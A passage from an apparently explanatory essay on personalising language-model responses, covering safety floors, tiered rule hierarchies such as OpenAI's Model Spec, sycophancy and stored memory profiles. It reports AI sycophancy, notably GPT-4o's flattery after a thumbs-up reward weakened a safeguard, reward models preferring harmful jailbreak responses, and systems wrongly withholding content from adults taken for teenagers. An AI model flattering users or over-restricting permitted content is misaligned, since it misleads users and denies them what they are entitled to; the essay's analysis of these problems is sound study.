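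To prevent this, a developer can limit how often breaches occur or check each response separately. With best-of-N, the system can discard every response below the floor and then rank the rest by the user's weights. But the filter has to be very accurate. Suppose 1% of the model's responses are harmful but pass the filter, and some users' weights rank those highest. Choosing the best of 16 would then give those users a harmful response about 15% of the time. Safety scorers make mistakes far more than 1% of the time on hard cases. In tests by Siththaranjan and colleagues, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs.

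Constraints can apply to more than safety. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents MOPO, which maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. Agnihotri argues that penalties and multipliers like λ often satisfy constraints only weakly or make training oscillate. MOPO instead alternates between steps that each have an exact formula, and Agnihotri reports that it works with models of several billion parameters. The experiments cover an assistant task and Reddit summaries, and include runs with different harmlessness thresholds.

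For personalisation, it matters who can adjust the thresholds. A developer could make the user's own weighted reward the primary objective and set one harmlessness threshold for all users. If users could lower that threshold, it would become one more preference setting. Thresholds can also be impossible to meet together, like the target scores in SteerLM and RiC.

### Who sets the limits?

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules. The company that provides the model has to block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material. That company, or one that builds an application on the model, can add its own restrictions and requirements. Users decide the rest, and no tier can override the one above it. The top tier follows national law, so where a government has outlawed criticism of itself, the tier meant to prevent serious harm would also require the model to refuse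 to criticise the government.

OpenAI uses a similar structure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, ranks instructions at five levels.

| Level | What it covers | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Mainly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or kind of user | OpenAI |
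| Developer | Instructions from companies that build on the model | Developers, within the levels above |
| User | Users' instructions, and defaults such as truthfulness | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Defaults such as tone and style | An explicit instruction, or a cue such as the user's history |

In ChatGPT, personalisation must never override anything above the guideline level. OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, other companies that use its models to follow the same rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the two lowest levels. Tone may shift gradually to suit the user, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone openly asks, so that the change is visible. A user can therefore ask for a speech defending a flat Earth, knowing that it won't be truthful or objective.

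Preference weights inferred from past choices are a cue from the user's history, so under these rules they can affect how long or formal an answer is but not which facts it contains. An instruction the user saved long ago is harder to classify, because it was explicit when they wrote it but they may have forgotten it since.

Some of OpenAI's rules protect users from their own preferences. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a root-level section in October 2025 that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. A lonely user who would always choose such language still can't switch this off. The argument for letting users decide is strongest here because no third party is at risk, but a person's choices in the moment can be poor evidence of what they would want on reflection. OpenAI's summaries of its later updates, in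 December 2025 and August 2026, mention new principles for teenagers and clearer guidance on false premises, but no change to the five levels.

Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that training will make a model follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour and can't cover every situation. The company has published tests to measure how far its models' behaviour departs from the spec.

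ChatGPT's settings stay mostly at the guideline level. In a January 2026 entry, OpenAI described a personalisation menu in which users choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. From the outside, this looks like a set of weights on named reward dimensions, but the entry doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model to respond to the settings, and it may not have used the methods in the research literature. The entry also describes a change to the model's default personality as a system prompt update, so the settings may rely heavily on written instructions.

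Warmth also shows why it is hard in practice to separate matters of taste from matters of fact. If the warm responses in the training data also tended to agree with the user, a model could learn to be more agreeable whenever it is warmer. A user who only wanted a kinder tone would then get less honest answers. A developer could test for this by asking the same factual questions at every warmth setting and checking whether the substance of the answers changes.

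### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become far too flattering. OpenAI explained the following month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The case is a real example of the problem with weighted sums, because a new reward for pleasing people reduced the influence of an older safeguard. It isn't evidence against personalisation itself, since the update was for every user. OpenAI also said that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

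Columbia Journalism Review describes a study of 38 people's interactions with several models, with memory switched on and off. One reported problem is that a model may fit a news update to the user's own politics, but 38 people are too few to show how common this is. In the comparison of eight methods described earlier, Dong and colleagues also measured safety and reported a worst-case loss of 20% after personalised training. One plausible cause is that people's everyday choices rarely involve safety, so training on them does little to preserve what the model had already learned about it.

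A randomised experiment found more mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to one of three versions of a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The first version kept no information between sessions, the second received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long intake survey.

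Participants' views of the model's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed over the five days mainly because they kept using it, and less because of personalisation. Without the unpersonalised group, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to memory. Personalisation did affect how participants shared information and responded to advice, and the two personalised versions had different effects. The team designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed smaller effects. Five days may also be too short for dependence to develop.

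Akbulut and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which disagree in a similar way. In a 2025 trial by Kirk and others, giving a model access to past conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend and to think that AI might be conscious, but didn't make it more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health. On persuasion, Hackenburg and others found that tailoring political arguments to a person had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. Matz and others, however, found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones. Access to personal information therefore doesn't reliably give a model power over its user, but the evidence of influence is strong enough to justify testing each product.

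Sycophancy can also harm people outside the conversation. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was right. The user may want a reply that takes their side, but some of the harm falls on the sister. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and others in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act generously in such conflicts. People don't follow advice blindly, though. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

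### When does knowing the user make an answer safer?

Some information about a user calls for more caution. A peanut recipe that is harmless to most people is dangerous to someone with an allergy, and a model can only avoid the danger if it knows about the allergy. A user's age can also call for more caution. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should refuse immersive romantic or violent role-play with these users and encourage them to involve a trusted adult when there are signs of danger.

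These cases are compatible with a limit that is the same for everyone. The developer can write the problem as

maximise w_u · φ(x, y) subject to safety(x, y, u) ≥ b

The floor b is the same for every user, but the safety score depends on facts about the user. The peanut recipe might score 2 for most people and −5 for the user with the allergy. The user's tastes, w_u, don't affect the safety score.

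Information that would relax a limit deserves more suspicion than information that would tighten one. Falsely claiming to be a nurse to get details of lethal doses could do much more harm than falsely claiming an allergy, which only means missing a recipe. A developer could therefore let unverified claims make the model more careful but require proof before they make it less careful, though this would sometimes frustrate real nurses. Extra caution based on a guess can also do harm, for example when a system mistakes an adult for a teenager and withholds something they are entitled to read.

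### What does a stored profile reveal?

Any system that adapts to people has to store information about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a paper accepted at the ACM Web Conference, analyses 2,050 memories that ChatGPT stored from 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without an instruction from the user. About 28% contained personal data as European data-protection law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

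The 96% figure shows that the option to save a memory gives users little control over what the system stores. It doesn't show that users objected to those memories, and many people may prefer a system that remembers useful details without a command. The researchers also found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had provided. The remaining 16%, or about 330 memories, aren't necessarily false, but they are the first place to look for unsupported guesses. The paper proposes a tool that warns people when a message is likely to lead to a sensitive inference and suggests another way to phrase it.

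Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined memories donated by more than 1,200 users and warns that a memory can survive after the user deletes the chat it came from. A detail mentioned while planning dinner can also influence a later answer about work or money. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT has since replaced its list of separate facts with a prose profile, which is divided into categories such as work and travel and updated in the background. The profile may be easier to read than a long list, but it can be harder to tell which conversation a statement came from.

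A list of preference weights is more private in some ways, because six numbers can't contain an address or a diagnosis. The weights can still reveal something sensitive if one of the base reward functions tracks, say, religious language, and the user has no way of seeing that it does. Kirk and colleagues also question how anyone could enforce a right to be forgotten once a large model has been trained on a user's data.

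In reward factorisation, if a rater's choices helped to train the base functions, deleting that rater's weights does not remove their influence on those functions. A new user's choices affect only their own weights, because adaptation keeps the base functions fixed. Deleting the choices and the weights therefore removes everything that adaptation learned about that user.

The weights might not need to leave the user's device. With best-of-N, the company could send several responses with their scores on each base function, and the device could apply the weights and display the response with the highest weighted score. The company would still see every prompt. It would also have to apply the safety floor before sending anything, since a user could read any response sent to the device, including those ranked last.
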